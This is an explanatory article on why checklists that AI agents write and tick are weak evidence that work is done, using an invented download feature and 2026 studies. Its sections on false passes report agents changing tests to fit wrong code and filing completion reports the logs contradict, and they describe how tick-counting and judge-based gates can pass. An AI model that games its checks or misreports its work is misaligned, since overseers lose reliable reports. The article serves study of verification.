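# Validating the checklists AI models write to judge work complete

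## What a completed checklist does and does not show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, reading files, writing and running code, and using the results to decide what to do next. People now give agents jobs that last for hours, such as adding a feature to an application or writing a research brief with citations. Someone then has to decide whether the job is done, often using a checklist, which is a list of criteria that a checker judges met or not met one by one. Many papers and tools call this a "rubric" and often give each item a weight. The documentation for Mastra's *Rubric scorer*, part of a toolkit for building agents, describes a rubric as "a checklist of criteria".

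An agent often writes its own checklist, does the work and then ticks the items. Whoever receives the work has to decide how much to trust the ticks. The work's appearance is weak evidence that it is complete. *Outcomes*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "good at producing things that look done". Its example is a tidy, footnoted research brief containing a quotation that no longer matches its source.

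### Why agents write their own lists

Part of the reason is that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and Anthropic found that models lose coherence on long tasks as that window fills. One remedy is to clear the window and start a new session, which has only what the previous session wrote down. A list of what is finished and what remains lets the new session continue the work. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of an early Anthropic method, the first session only prepares for later ones and writes no features. Its preparation includes a list of requirements, often more than 200, which all start out as "not passing".

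Agents also write their own checklists because most requests come without a test. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, a user who types "add photo sharing to my app" leaves potentially thousands of requirements unstated, and the model has to guess at them. Someone has to turn the request into criteria before the work can be checked, and the agent is the cheapest option. In a later system that Anthropic built, a planning agent expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Before each stretch of work, the coding agent and a testing agent agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. For one stretch, the level editor of a video game maker, they agreed on 27 criteria. When a stronger model came out, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into stretches but kept the planner, because without it the coding agent started building before it had specified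 anything and delivered fewer features. Better models seem to have reduced the need for checklists as a memory aid more than the need to spell out what a short request means.

Here, "request" means what the person who wants the work needs, including what they left unsaid. The specification is the written statement of the request, and it may be incomplete or wrong. The builder is the person or agent that does the work. The checker is the person, model or program that applies the checklist to the work. Sometimes the builder and the checker are the same agent.

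### An invented example

Suppose a small firm runs a web application that stores documents for its customers. The firm, the agent and the code in this example are all invented. The firm asks an agent to "let users download their documents", and the agent writes six criteria:

1. A signed-in user sees a "Download" button beside each document on their documents page.
2. Clicking the button saves the file under its original name.
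3. The downloaded file is identical, byte for byte, to the file the user uploaded.
4. Downloads work for every file type the application accepts: PDF, Word and JPEG.
5. A request for a document that does not exist produces a "not found" page, not a crash.
6. A visitor who has not signed in gets the login page instead of the file.

The agent writes the code, tests it and correctly ticks all six items. But it never listed "a user cannot download someone else's document", and the code doesn't enforce it. The code checks only that the visitor has signed in and that the document exists before sending the file. Each document's web address contains its number, so a customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address bar gets another customer's contract.

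Nobody at the firm would accept this if they knew, but nobody stated the requirement explicitly, and only the word "their" implies it. Criterion 6 arguably makes matters worse, because a reader who skims the list will see that it deals with access and move on.

The verdict on this work is a false pass, meaning a verdict of complete on work that is wrong. The agent would have produced a false fail, a verdict of incomplete on work that is right, if it had written the ownership check but then rejected the good code for missing a criterion it had added and the firm had no use for, such as every download finishing within one second.

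### The claims inside "all items complete"

A report that all items are complete implies three claims. The first is that the list is valid, meaning that work passes it if and only if the work satisfies the request. The second is that the work actually meets every ticked item. The third is that the checker applied the list that people agreed on.

In the story as told, only the validity of the list fails. Small changes to the story would make the other claims fail too, and the firm would still receive the same column of ticks. Suppose the agent tests criterion 4 with a PDF and ticks it, while Word files come out corrupted. The criterion was fine, but the verdict is wrong. Or suppose the firm reads the list before work begins and adds the missing item as a seventh criterion. The agent finds it awkward to satisfy and rewords it to "the documents page shows each user only their own documents",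 which was already true. The firm's list was good and every verdict on the reworded list is correct, but customers can still open one another's contracts. A frozen checklist, which someone finalises before seeing the work and the builder cannot change, guards against this last kind of failure.

Written as a chain of inference, the reasoning that someone relies on when they accept ticked work goes like this:

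- The verdicts are correct, so the work meets the list that the checker applied.
- That list is the agreed list, so the work meets the agreed list.
- Any work that meets the agreed list satisfies the request, so this work does.

If any step fails, the conclusion no longer follows, though it may still be true. An agent might write the ownership check out of habit without listing it, in which case the code would be good even though the list of six ticked items was incomplete. A gap in the list therefore does not prove that the work is wrong, but the ticks give no information about the missing item, so someone has to inspect the work itself.

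The last step also uses only half of the definition of validity, because accepting work requires only that nothing wrong can pass. The other half, that nothing right can fail, matters for avoiding wasted effort, because superfluous items send an agent back to repair things that were never broken.

A checklist's validity therefore depends on its results across all the work it might be used to judge, good and bad, so one delivery cannot establish it. A direct way to test validity is with a seeded fault, an error put into the work on purpose to see whether any criterion fails. If the firm deleted the ownership check from a correct version of the download feature, all six criteria would still be met.

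The six ticks still have some value. If the verdicts are correct, files arrive intact and people without an account get the login page, so the firm can stop worrying about those two things.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the work meets the list, from validation, which checks whether the list captures the request. Verification includes checking that the verdicts are correct and that the checker used the agreed list.

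Verification and validation need different materials. Someone verifying the download feature needs the code, the six criteria and a record of what the firm agreed to. A program can do much of this work, since comparing two files byte for byte takes no judgement. Someone validating the list needs the request, which is not in the list, so they have to go back to the firm or think about who else has an account. GitHub leaves this to the developer, who should ask at every phase whether the specification captures what they want and whether the AI missed edge cases. Extra verification cannot make up for a lack of validation, because rerunning the six checks will not reveal that a seventh is missing.

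Software tools use these words more loosely, so a reader who sees "validated" in an agent's report should find out what was validated and against what. Two widely available completion gates, which are rules software uses to decide when an agent may move on or stop, show why.

### Spec Kit counts ticks

Spec Kit is GitHub's open-source toolkit for building software with coding agents. The developer describes a feature, and the agent writes a specification, a technical plan, a list of tasks and finally the code. In May 2026 GitHub reported that the project had over 200 contributors and more than 106,000 stars, which are roughly user bookmarks, so its conventions have spread widely.

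Under the instructions in GitHub's Spec Kit repository as of April 2026, the agent must count the ticked and empty boxes in every file in the feature's checklist folder just before it starts coding. If no box is empty, the overall status is PASS and the agent proceeds without asking. If any box is empty, the agent shows a table of counts and asks the user whether to go ahead anyway, and a "yes" is enough. The status depends only on whether there are empty boxes, so the rule, read literally, would pass a checklist file with no items in it. If the feature has no checklist folder, the agent skips the count.

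The checklist items concern how well the specification is written, and they are ticked before the feature's code exists. A filled-in example published by the open-source project CNOE (2026) includes the items "Requirements are testable and unambiguous", "Edge cases are identified" and "Scope is clearly bounded". A note beneath them reads "All 16 checklist items pass validation." Someone who found that note in a project folder could easily mistake it for a statement about working software. The example also has a tick for having no "needs clarification" markers left, although the same note mentions open planning questions recorded elsewhere in the specification. Those questions can properly wait for the planning stage, but the tick means only that the document contains no such markers, not that every question has been answered.

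Spec Kit can also generate custom checklists for areas such as security or user experience, and the instructions for these also stress that items should test the requirements, not the product. *Speckit Checklist Skill*, a copy of the instructions published by h3y6e, calls the checklists "unit tests for English" (a unit test is a small automatic check on one piece of code). It gives "Verify landing page displays 3 episode cards" as an example of a wrong item. The right item checks whether the specification gives the number and layout of the episodes. The instructions call the first kind of check verification of behaviour and the second validation of requirement quality. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* warns, "Checked custom items do not mean implementation work is complete."

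Validating the quality of requirements is narrower than validating a list against a request, because a specification can be clear, consistent and measurable and still describe the wrong product. Some of the items are meant to catch omissions, though, and they could help. One of the sample security items in h3y6e's copy reads "Are authentication requirements specified for all protected resources?" For the invented download feature the answer is yes, since criterion 6 requires a login. But authentication establishes who a visitor is, while the missing criterion is about what that visitor may open. Another sample item, on whether the specification defines data protection requirements for sensitive information, might have led a careful reviewer to the gap, though a hurried one could have ticked it.

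The meaning of a completed checklist depends heavily on who ticked the boxes, which the number of ticks doesn't reveal. Under GitHub's current guide, a reviewer owns the custom checklists, but the commands that write and clarify the specification also maintain its built-in checklist, so the agent is grading its own document. Ticks can also go out of date, because each applies only to the version that was checked. In May 2026, the Spec Kit collaborator mnriem proposed in *Re-validate spec quality checklist after clarify updates spec* (2026) that the agent re-judge every built-in item whenever it revises the specification, and untick any item that no longer passes.

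Spec Kit does check the code later. The April instruction file has the agent confirm, once it has finished coding, that the features match the specification and that the tests pass. A further command, which GitHub calls "converge", compares the code with the specification, plan and tasks and adds new tasks for whatever is missing. These checks are useful, but they still rely on the specification. If nobody wrote down that customers' documents are private from one another, running "converge" will not add that requirement.

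### Mastra stops when the judge is satisfied

Mastra's gate judges finished work against a list of criteria that the developer supplies. A second language model, the judge, grades the agent's output on each criterion separately and gives a reason. Mastra's scorer then returns 1 if the judge found every required criterion met and 0 otherwise. The surrounding program treats 1 as "task complete", and the agent stops. If the score is 0, the agent receives the judge's reasons as feedback and tries again, until it scores 1 or reaches a preset limit on steps. An agent that has stopped may therefore have run out of steps before finishing the task.

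For a report on AI in education, the sample criteria in Mastra's documentation require only that the response include an analysis section and concrete recommendations. A report with a mistaken analysis and bad recommendations would meet both. A developer can also make a criterion optional, so that the judge grades and reports it but it doesn't affect the score. If the firm's seventh criterion were optional, the judge could report it as unmet and the agent would still stop. When the scorer finds no list, it returns 1, the same score it gives work that meets every criterion.

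Neither the rule Mastra describes nor Spec Kit's count tests whether the criteria are the right ones. A similar feature for Claude agents, described in Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, comes slightly closer. The user must supply the rubric, and a separate grader applies it in a fresh model session, without seeing the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The grader can return "satisfied", which ends the work, "needs revision", which starts another round, or "failed", which means the rubric does not fit the task, for example because the rubric and the task description contradict each other. That would catch a rubric for a financial model attached to a request for a download button. It would probably not catch the problem with the firm's six criteria, because a list that leaves out other people's documents does not contradict "let users download their documents".

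## How work can pass every item and still be wrong

In the invented example, all six ticks were correct, but the feature the firm received let customers read one another's contracts. A missing requirement is only one cause of a false pass, and the other causes leave different evidence for a reviewer to find.

Some of the most detailed evidence on how agents' own checks fail comes from engineering software. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave agents 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a way of calculating how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. The agents ran on six models and could test and revise their code before handing it in. In 1,020 attempts, they handed in 926 programs. The researchers compared the programs' output with that of reference programs and found that 249 of the 926 were wrong, a little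 over a quarter.

The agent had run some checks of its own in all 249 cases. Three language models read each case's record and labelled what was wrong with those checks. A case could receive several labels. A fourth model decided the 145 cases in which the three did not fully agree.

| What was wrong with the agent's checks | Cases | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 | 73.1% |
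| The agent relied on general plausibility checks | 175 | 70.3% |
| The code and the expected results shared an unvalidated assumption or error | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent edited the code after testing and did not check it again | 15 | 6.0% |
| The tests were too lenient to detect real errors | 11 | 4.4% |

These shares cover only the failures. Hamdi and colleagues did not label the 677 correct programs, whose tests may have been just as thin. The table therefore doesn't show how much each weakness raises the risk of a wrong result.

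### A requirement is missing from the list

A reviewer who checked the download feature against the original six items would find no failed test or unchecked box to investigate. The reviewer can go back to the request and also try things that aren't on the list, such as opening another customer's document.

The most common label in the finite element study is close to this. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program that calculates how a solid object moves under load, and tested it only on a cube lined up with the coordinate axes. The program passed those tests but failed on a shape divided into distorted blocks. The label covers both a missing item, if the agent's list had said only "works on a cube", and an item ticked too early, if the list had said "works on any shape".

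A gap in the list can also cause problems later. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that a builder can implement a specification correctly and still test only the behaviours it had in mind, and they found this in their own experiment. Suppose the agent had written the ownership check without listing or testing it. Months later, the firm asks for a way to share documents with an accountant. An agent rewrites the same function and drops the check, and all six original tests still pass. Rereading the tests is unlikely to help the builder notice the gap, since it overlooked the same behaviour when it chose them.

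### The work and the list share a misreading

Suppose some of the firm's customers are companies whose employees have separate logins. The firm wants each person to be able to open only the documents they uploaded, but the agent takes "user" to mean the customer company. It adds a seventh criterion, "a user cannot download another user's document", but its code checks only whether the document belongs to the person's company, and it tests this with two accounts from different companies. The test passes even though employees of the same company can open each other's documents, including the personnel manager's files.

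This is probably harder to catch than a missing item, because a reviewer who thinks of ownership will find the right sentence on the list, with a passing test beside it, and move on. The reviewer could spot the problem in the test data, where no two accounts belong to colleagues.

Sion and April describe the general problem, in which a builder derives both the program and the tests from one interpretation of the specification. If that interpretation is wrong, the program can pass the tests even though neither matches the specification, and running the tests again won't reveal the error. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the same interpretation, for instance by reading the builder's code or notes. Even then, two sessions of one model share their training data and may share some misreadings.

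In the finite element study, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in a task about metal that hardens as it deforms. It used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests, so the tests passed, but four of the five independent checks failed. Claude Opus 5 had the fewest failures of the six models, but 7 of its 19 failures also involved an error shared by the work and its tests.

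### A criterion tests a convenient stand-in

The agent might instead have written the criterion "Each document's web address contains a random 32-character code that nobody could guess." That is easy to test, and the tick would be correct. But the firm wants only authorized people to open the document, and anyone who receives a forwarded link, or finds one in the browser history of a shared computer, can still read the contract.

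A precise, measurable item may look more rigorous to a reviewer than the plain sentence it replaced. It helps to ask whether each item could be true while the customer still has the problem. Mastra's sample criterion about an analysis section could be met without the problem being solved.

The plausibility checks in the finite element study are stand-ins too. GLM-5.2's checks included whether the matrix relating forces to movements was symmetric and whether the program gave the expected response when an object moved without deforming. It treated the results as confirmation that its method was right, but the program failed on distorted blocks. Such checks catch some errors, but many wrong programs would pass them. In 137 of the 249 cases, the agent both relied on general checks and tested too few situations.

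A grader may read code instead of running it, but such a review reveals almost nothing about whether the program works. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), five models built, extended or improved other software agents across 25 tasks. For the ten tasks that started from scratch, a model also graded the finished source code without running it. Excluding the weakest builder, programs that scored zero in use averaged 44.2 out of 100 for their code, while programs that scored above zero averaged 45.8.

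### A tick without an adequate check

Sometimes the criterion is right but the agent checks it poorly. For example, an agent might test downloads with only a PDF and then tick "every file type." In a less obvious case, an agent runs six good tests and they all pass. It then notices that file names with accents come out garbled, changes the code that names files, and delivers the work without rerunning the tests. Its ticks are based on tests of the earlier version, so they don't show that the delivered version works.

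A completed checklist looks the same whether the work is right or wrong. A reviewer with the agent's log can take a minute to compare the time of the last test run with the time of the last edit, and can also check what each test would have accepted.

Both problems occur in the finite element study. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its code after the tests had passed, and the new version gave negative values for accumulated permanent strain, a total that can only grow. Fourteen of the 15 late edits happened in a simple set-up that let an agent submit if its most recent run had ended without an error, even if it had changed the code since. In another case, Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement it was meant to measure, so a structure that never moved would have passed.

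An item such as "someone else has reviewed the change" can also pass without a human review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes to open-source software, counted the comments that accounts other than the author's left on proposed changes. In the crewAI project, 220 of 283 changes by agents had a comment from a maintainer's account saying that a crew of AI agents had done the review. On 162 of those 220 changes, it was the only comment from another account. Someone who checked the item by counting comments would conclude that a maintainer had looked at the work.

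### Completion reports compared with the record

An agent usually submits its ticked checklist with a written report that the job is done. Wang and colleagues compared such reports with the agent's log, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it, so poor performance on hidden cases alone did not count.

Of 50 runs that built an agent from nothing, 42 ended with a final report, and the record contradicted 6 of those reports. Of 25 runs that tried to improve an existing agent, 19 ended with a report, and the record contradicted 3. Of the 61 reports, 40 claimed the work was complete. All nine contradicted reports were in this group, a little over a fifth of it. The record contradicted none of the other 21, which admitted partial completion or failure.

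In four of the six unsupported reports in the first group, the model vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 called its web research agent complete and validated, and said that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the judge had given both practice cases 5 out of 100 and reported no matching citations.

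A report can match the record even when the work is bad. In the 50 runs that built an agent from scratch, 17 completion claims matched the record, but only three runs scored above 50 out of 100 on hidden cases. At least 14 of the 17 claims were therefore about work that scored 50 or less.

Some of the delivered agents misreported their own results too when they ran. Wang and colleagues also had builders add features to existing agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something, the delivered agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. Someone who commissions an agent may therefore get unreliable reports from both the builder and the agent it delivers.

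### The list, the test or the reading changes to fit the work

The firm's agent could also tick items by changing what counts as a pass. Suppose the application compresses photographs when a customer uploads them, so a downloaded JPEG differs from the original and the test for criterion 3 fails. The agent could reword the criterion to "the downloaded file opens correctly". It could instead replace the test's expected file with the compressed one. Or it could change neither, note that the difference is normal for images, and tick the item.

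A reviewer who sees only the final state would find a ticked item in each case and a passing test in the first two. The history also shows that a test failed, the code stayed the same, and the test or the wording changed. That pattern doesn't prove a fault, because tests can be wrong and the firm may not mind compressed photographs. But the agent needs a reason for the change that doesn't come from its own output, and the firm should decide whether compression is acceptable.

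Kimi K3 had no such reason in another metal-hardening task. Its test contained a correct value for the expected stress. When the code's result did not match, Kimi K3 replaced that value with a calculation that reproduced the code's wrong answer. The revised test passed, but the unchanged code failed three of five independent checks. Models differed in how often they did this, although the numbers are small. The label applied to 10 of Kimi K3's 37 failures and to none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26.

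### A check that ends the loop acts as a reward

Coding agents usually run the tests, fix the code and repeat until everything passes. Sion and April argue that a check which ends this loop works as a reward, whatever its author intended. Visible tests sample only a small part of what users might do, so far more programs pass them than satisfy the specification. The loop stops at the first program that passes, and nothing in it favours one that also satisfies the specification. Some agents also game the tests. An audit described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found gaming, or opportunities for it, in about two-thirds of runs on one science benchmark.

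To measure the effect, Sion and April define an evaluation gap. It compares the tests a builder can see with hidden tests that someone derives from the same specification and never shows to the builder:

evaluation gap = share of programs that pass the visible tests − share that pass the hidden tests

Suppose 20 agents each build the download feature. Eighteen of the programs pass the visible tests, and 12 pass the hidden ones, which add large Word files and very long file names. The pass rates are 90% and 60%, a gap of 30 percentage points. At least six of the 18 programs that pass the visible tests are therefore unfinished.

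A gap of zero would not show that the programs are good, because both sets of tests come from the same specification and would miss any requirement it leaves out. Hidden tests can also be too strict, which makes the gap look larger than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this problem in coding benchmarks that borrow tests from real projects, where a developer who writes a test for one particular change may not allow for other valid solutions.

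Sion and April distinguish three other gaps. The requirement gap is between what people need and what the specification states. The conformance gap is between the specification and the program. The model gap is between the assumptions made about the program's surroundings and what happens in real use, as when the firm assumes small files and a customer stores enormous scans. Checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. Keeping tests hidden deals with the evaluation gap, but the requirement and model gaps need people's judgement and experience from real use.

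Tests can miss many errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison that kept the programs from 26 models fixed and changed only the tests. Measured success fell by as much as 19 to 29 percent, depending on how many attempts each model had. It also describes an audit that added tests to SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks from real projects, and found 345 patches that had wrongly counted as passing.

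In AgentSWE, 11 of the runs that built an agent from scratch ended development with scores of at least 90 out of 100 on the two practice cases the builder could see, but they averaged 9.9 on the six hidden cases. That comparison is harsh because the hidden cases deliberately cover stated requirements that the practice cases leave out. The tasks that involved improving an existing agent allow a fairer comparison, since both sets of cases came from the same pool. On those tasks, the chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones.

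Some of that difference is luck. Each builder could submit several versions, and the benchmark kept the one with the best visible score, which favours versions that happened to do well on the visible cases. In 19 of the 25 runs, the chosen version solved at most one more case than the next best. A firm that asks an agent to keep trying until the tests pass selects in much the same way.

### Passing tests and usable work

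Even hidden tests may not cover everything that the person receiving the work wants. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with manual review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that none was ready to use as it stood.

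Four of those 15 passed all the tests. One of the four had a fault in its core function, three had poor or missing documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes on average to fix such a submission. The study was small, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and the model is now old.

In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects judged 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of those, so METR adjusted the results for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. Even after the adjustment,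 the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the score from the tests.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, which makes them false passes by any standard. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Whether those are false passes depends on the request. A maintainer who will work with the code for years wants it to be readable, even if that isn't in the bug report, while someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care. The opposite mistake, failing a valid patch, seems to have been rarer. In a small check of patches that had failed the tests, METR found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues.

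The figure of one half should not be applied to current agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching from the benchmark METR had used because it was increasingly contaminated, which generally means that models may have been trained on the tasks or their solutions.

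FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, includes maintainers' standards in its grading. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines hidden tests with a checklist written by maintainers, which covers whether the code works, leaves existing features intact and follows the project's conventions. A patch fails if it misses any criterion that a maintainer would treat as a reason to reject it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models of the time struggled, and that the benchmark wrongly passes work far less often than SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how such agents are measured. Still, its results suggest that maintainers can write down much of what ordinary tests leave out. But each task took about 40 hours of effort, which few firms would spend on a small feature such as a download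 button.

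## What model-written criteria leave out

Few firms can put as much effort into a checklist as went into FrontierCode's, so most agents work from lists that a model wrote. In 2026, several research groups measured how much these lists leave out, mostly by comparing them with lists people had written for the same requests.

### One judge with three different lists

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,147 pairs of responses to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday matters. People had already marked one response in each pair as better. A judge model reads the request and both responses and picks one. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the response people preferred, so guessing would score about 50%.

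Expert annotators also wrote a checklist for every request, usually with four to six yes-or-no items. Two annotators worked separately, and a senior reviewer merged their versions and removed anything subjective or inessential. The annotators saw the request but not the two responses, so they could not tailor the items to favour the better one.

Each judge model then worked under three conditions: with no list, with a list it had written from the request, and with the human list.

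| Judge model | No list | Its own list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The last two columns use the same model, pairs, judging instructions and settings, and differ only in the list. Replacing GPT-5.1's own list with the human one raised its accuracy by 28 points. A different list would not have helped much if the model were just bad at comparing responses, so GPT-5.1 could apply the right criteria fairly well but hadn't come up with them. Its own list gave it 3.1 points, about a tenth of the 31.4 it gained from the human list.

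People struggled with the model-written lists too. On 100 randomly chosen pairs, they were 92% accurate with the human-written lists but only 61% accurate with lists written by Gemini. So even a careful person who follows a poor list will reach many wrong verdicts.

### How much the lists missed

To see what was wrong with the lists themselves, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the human lists item by item. They used two measures:

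recall = human items matched by at least one generated item ÷ all human items

unmatched-item rate = generated items that match no human item ÷ all generated items

Suppose the firm in the download example had written five criteria, and four of the agent's six each matched a different one of them. Recall would be 80% and the unmatched-item rate 33%. If the criterion the agent missed was the one about other people's documents, the faulty feature would still have passed despite the 80% recall.

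A generated item counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as the human item, so a general item about quality did not match a specific one about formatting. A model did the matching and agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200 items. The comparison covered five published methods for generating lists.

| Method | Average number of items | Recall | Unmatched-item rate |
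|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

A long checklist can still be incomplete. Auto-Rubric wrote about 13 items per request, two or three times as many as the annotators usually did, but missed most of the items the annotators wrote. CheckEval covered the annotators' items best, probably because it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

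Even at CheckEval's recall of 53.8%, very few lists would be complete if each requirement's chance of appearing were independent of the others. For a request with five requirements, the chance that all five appear would be 0.538⁵, or about 4.5%. A 90% chance of a complete list would require recall of about 98%. Real omissions are probably not independent. A model may cover everything in an easy request and miss several things in a hard one, which would make complete lists more common than 4.5% at the same average recall. But someone who accepts work needs the whole list to be right, and average recall is a poor guide to how often that happens.

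Sampling more lists from the models did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 sampled lists instead of 4, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at around 57%. Asking the models to revise their lists changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and did not always raise it. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two items drawn at random from the human list.

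### Two inverted verdicts

In one of the pairs, the user had asked for Java code to convert queries from SQL, a common database language, to the format used by the MongoDB database, and wanted it to "handle all the cases". No realistic program could do that, so the human list required the response to admit this and say which cases it would cover. The model's list treated "all the cases" as achievable and required a particular software library and design pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned.

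One response was a partial converter that claimed to handle everything. The other explained the problem and offered a converter for a defined subset. The second, honest response won under the human list, but under the model's list it failed for being incomplete and the first response won.

Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written list required the response to notice the missing rate, ask for it, and avoid calculating a figure from a guess. Under the model's list, which checked the arithmetic, a response that asked for the rate failed because it contained no number, while one that assumed 3% passed.

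Neither generated list gave credit for pointing out a problem with the task, because both were written as if it could be done as worded. The safety pairs, where the better response was often a refusal, showed the same gap. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in only 25.3% of those pairs with lists from the OpenRubric method, far worse than guessing, compared with 91.3% with human lists.

This matters for agents that write their own checklists, because an agent that must tick every item has a reason not to report that an item is impossible. If the firm's application keeps only compressed photographs, no code can return the originals, but an agent that reported this would meet none of the six criteria.

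### How far the result carries

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. They kept a pair if the request had several stated or unstated requirements, or if the worse response looked better because it was longer, tidier or more confident. They also kept pairs on which judge models had made at least two reasoning errors. These filters partly explain why some models did worse than guessing when they had no list, and they probably make the gap between the lists larger than it would be on ordinary requests.

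The human list is also only a reference. In the savings example, some users would have preferred an answer that assumed 3% and said so. Experts also make plain mistakes. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed errors in checklists that experts wrote for financial research. Three analysts working in-house for the project compared expert lists with generated ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and all three preferred the generated lists overall. The generated lists came from a long process of research and review guided by experts, so the result doesn't carry over to a list an agent writes in one go.

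Many of the unmatched items were probably reasonable checks that the annotators had left out or worded more narrowly, so Zhang and colleagues' term for the unmatched-item rate, "hallucination rate", is too harsh. When they had another model rate how necessary individual items were, it gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of model-written items and 10.1% of human ones. The unmatched-item rates were much higher, at 54% to 76%.

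Even with the human-written lists, accuracy reached only about 85%. Part of the shortfall comes from how the models applied the lists. One judge model marked a response as failing a mandatory item but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Another judge's list required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format, but it chose a response with a fictional quarterback because that response met four of the five items. On the 100 pairs that people also judged, they were nine points more accurate than Gemini with the same human-written lists.

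### Newer models and better procedures

The models in RubricBench date from early 2026 or before. In October 2026, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues) tested six ways of generating lists on the same pairs, and accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 59.8%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they count only pairs in which the list gave the two responses clearly different scores. The study suggests that better procedures had not closed the gap. It provides little evidence about better models, since GPT-5.1 or smaller models wrote the lists.

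A newer model did much better on a different kind of task. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the documents for four due-diligence assignments, in which a reviewer looks for problems before a company makes a deal. When the model wrote a list in a single call, its recall against the experts' lists ranged from 66% to 85% across three types of assignment. These figures may be too high, because the matching was less strict than in RubricBench and the same model wrote the lists and did the matching.

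At the average recall of 78%, a model would have about a 29% chance of covering all five requirements, again assuming independence. But the experts' lists for these assignments had 58 to 73 items. On the governance review, where recall was 66%, the model missed about 20 of 59 items.

Karkehabadi and colleagues then had the model search the documents in different ways: going through the contracts provision by provision, following each person or company from document to document, and starting from stated facts. Each new kind of search added 6 to 10 percentage points of recall, while generating more items from the existing searches added at most 1.5 points. This fits RubricBench's finding that extra samples don't help, and it suggests that changing how a model looks at the task helps more than having it try again.

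The combined searches found 88% of the experts' items, but among 336 to 478 candidates per assignment. When a simple automatic ranking selected 60 candidates, recall fell to 35%, although an ideal selection of 60 would have kept it at 88%. A short list can therefore omit a requirement that the model generated, so asking the agent which requirements it considered and dropped may reveal useful ones.

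An item can also be present but too vague to catch an error. For example, "states the company's debt ratio" passes an answer with the wrong ratio because it doesn't specify the correct value, such as 4.2. In the financial research study, GPT-5.6 Sol's single-call lists matched only 33% to 46% of the experts' criteria when a match had to include the correct value. When the value didn't matter, the simpler methods that Lee and colleagues tested, including single-call lists, covered 47% to 95%. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a similar problem in health questions, where models captured the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria.

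### Eight ways a list can fail

RubricBench can't detect omissions in the human lists, because it treats anything missing from them as not required. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, avoided this by having experts criticise the lists directly. Three experts examined each of 85 lists from five collections, two written by people and three generated automatically. They revised their categories of failure until no new kinds turned up, and ended with eight. In a final round of labelling, pairs of experts agreed 87% of the time.

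| Failure | What it means | Human lists | Generated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criteria | No item covers at least one expected requirement | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | The list judges the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% |
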